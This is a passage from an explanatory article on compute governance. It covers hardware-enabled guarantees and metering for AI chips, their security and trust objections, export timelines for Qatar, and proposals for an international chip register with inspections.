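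| Counters already on Nvidia's H100 | Count operations and data transfers | Built for finding faults, so an operator could tamper with them |
| Metering with a license check | Stops the chip when its allowance runs out | No working prototype |
| Full flexHEG | Proves claims about training and enforces rules | Proposed; several years of development |

Some parts of a flexHEG already exist. Companies sell chips that encrypt data while processing it and can prove to a customer which software they are running. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest an early version in which a server's network card does the guarantee processor's job, and locks, seals and cameras provide physical protection.

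The full version, with on-chip metering, would come too late for the chips Washington has already approved. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that chipmakers would need at least 18 months to develop metering. If they started now, it would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. Qatar's quota runs out at the end of that year, so most of its 300,000 chips would probably arrive without metering. BIS could still require seals, cameras and modified network cards at Qatari sites as a condition of delivery.

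### Objections about security, trust and sales

Engineers have not settled on a secure design for chips that need a license to run. Small circuits spread across a chip are hard to disable all at once, but an attacker can get at each of them. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but defeating it defeats the whole system. It could also slow the chip down because all traffic passes through it, and Ansari found no published measurement of how much. Thieves would also try to steal the issuer's signing key, which would let them license smuggled chips.

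The damage from a few compromised devices depends on what the system protects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If it had altered 10,000, about the fewest anyone would want for a large secret training run, they would almost certainly catch one. But a thief might need only one altered device to extract a model's weights, and the chance that it would be tested is 0.1 percent.

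Foreign buyers have to trust the designer too. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A government that remembers this will wonder whether an American guarantee processor does more than its designer says. Publishing the design would help, but hidden flaws in a physical enclosure are hard to find. Rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor and require both processors to authorize the chip before it runs. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost of the security features from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

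Whoever issues the licenses can switch the chips off. If only Washington issues them, the buyer has paid for hardware containing the "kill switch" that Europeans complained about in June. If several states have to agree, the buyer is safer, but Washington cannot act alone. Export hawks therefore want the first design, and foreign buyers want the second.

American chipmakers could lose sales if they sell licensed chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and the company publicly denied that its chips had any kill switch. Under the satellite controls, customers left over lesser worries when another supplier had a comparable product. Huawei has no comparable product for large training clusters, so few buyers could leave now, but it may have more to offer by the time the first licensed chips go on sale. Petrie and colleagues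 expect some gain in return, because Washington could approve exports to countries it now considers too risky.

### Inspecting clusters under an international agreement

Governments could also check large clusters by counting chips and sending inspectors, which would not require redesigning the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its user, modeled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Member states would declare their large data centers, and inspectors would compare the chips there with the register. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites, which give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity.

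Inspection could start sooner than hardware limits and would give no government an off switch. But counting chips does not show what they are used to train. The two methods would work best together, since inspectors could check that nobody had moved or opened the sealed devices. Ansari argues that hardware for this purpose should reliably show tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not be impossible to break.

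A record of exported chips would be the natural first step, and the United States is well placed to compile one because US companies designed most of the chips. BIS knows what it has licensed and receives monthly reports from American companies that use the exemption in Malaysia and four other countries. For most shipments to countries such as Germany, BIS would have to get the figures from the sellers.

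The largest gap in an American record of chips would be in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That is enough power to run about 700,000 GB300s, or a larger number of older chips, which each draw less. The record would not include Huawei's chips either. China would have to declare both, and other countries would need a way to verify what it declared.

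The kind of limit governments choose also affects what inspectors could enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors can estimate the maximum number a cluster could have performed from its chip count and the time elapsed. But at the current rate of improvement in methods, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about an eighth as many two years later, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Amodei considered a limit on computing power in September and now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Those would not go out of date in the same way, but inspectors could not tell whether a developer had crossed one by counting chips. Someone would have to test the model, and a foreign government is much more likely to let inspectors count its chips than examine its best models.

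China has so far rejected slowing down, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Singer thinks this could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If China does change its position, negotiators will need to know where the world's chips are. If a register is started now, they won't have to reconstruct years of sales by companies that may no longer exist.
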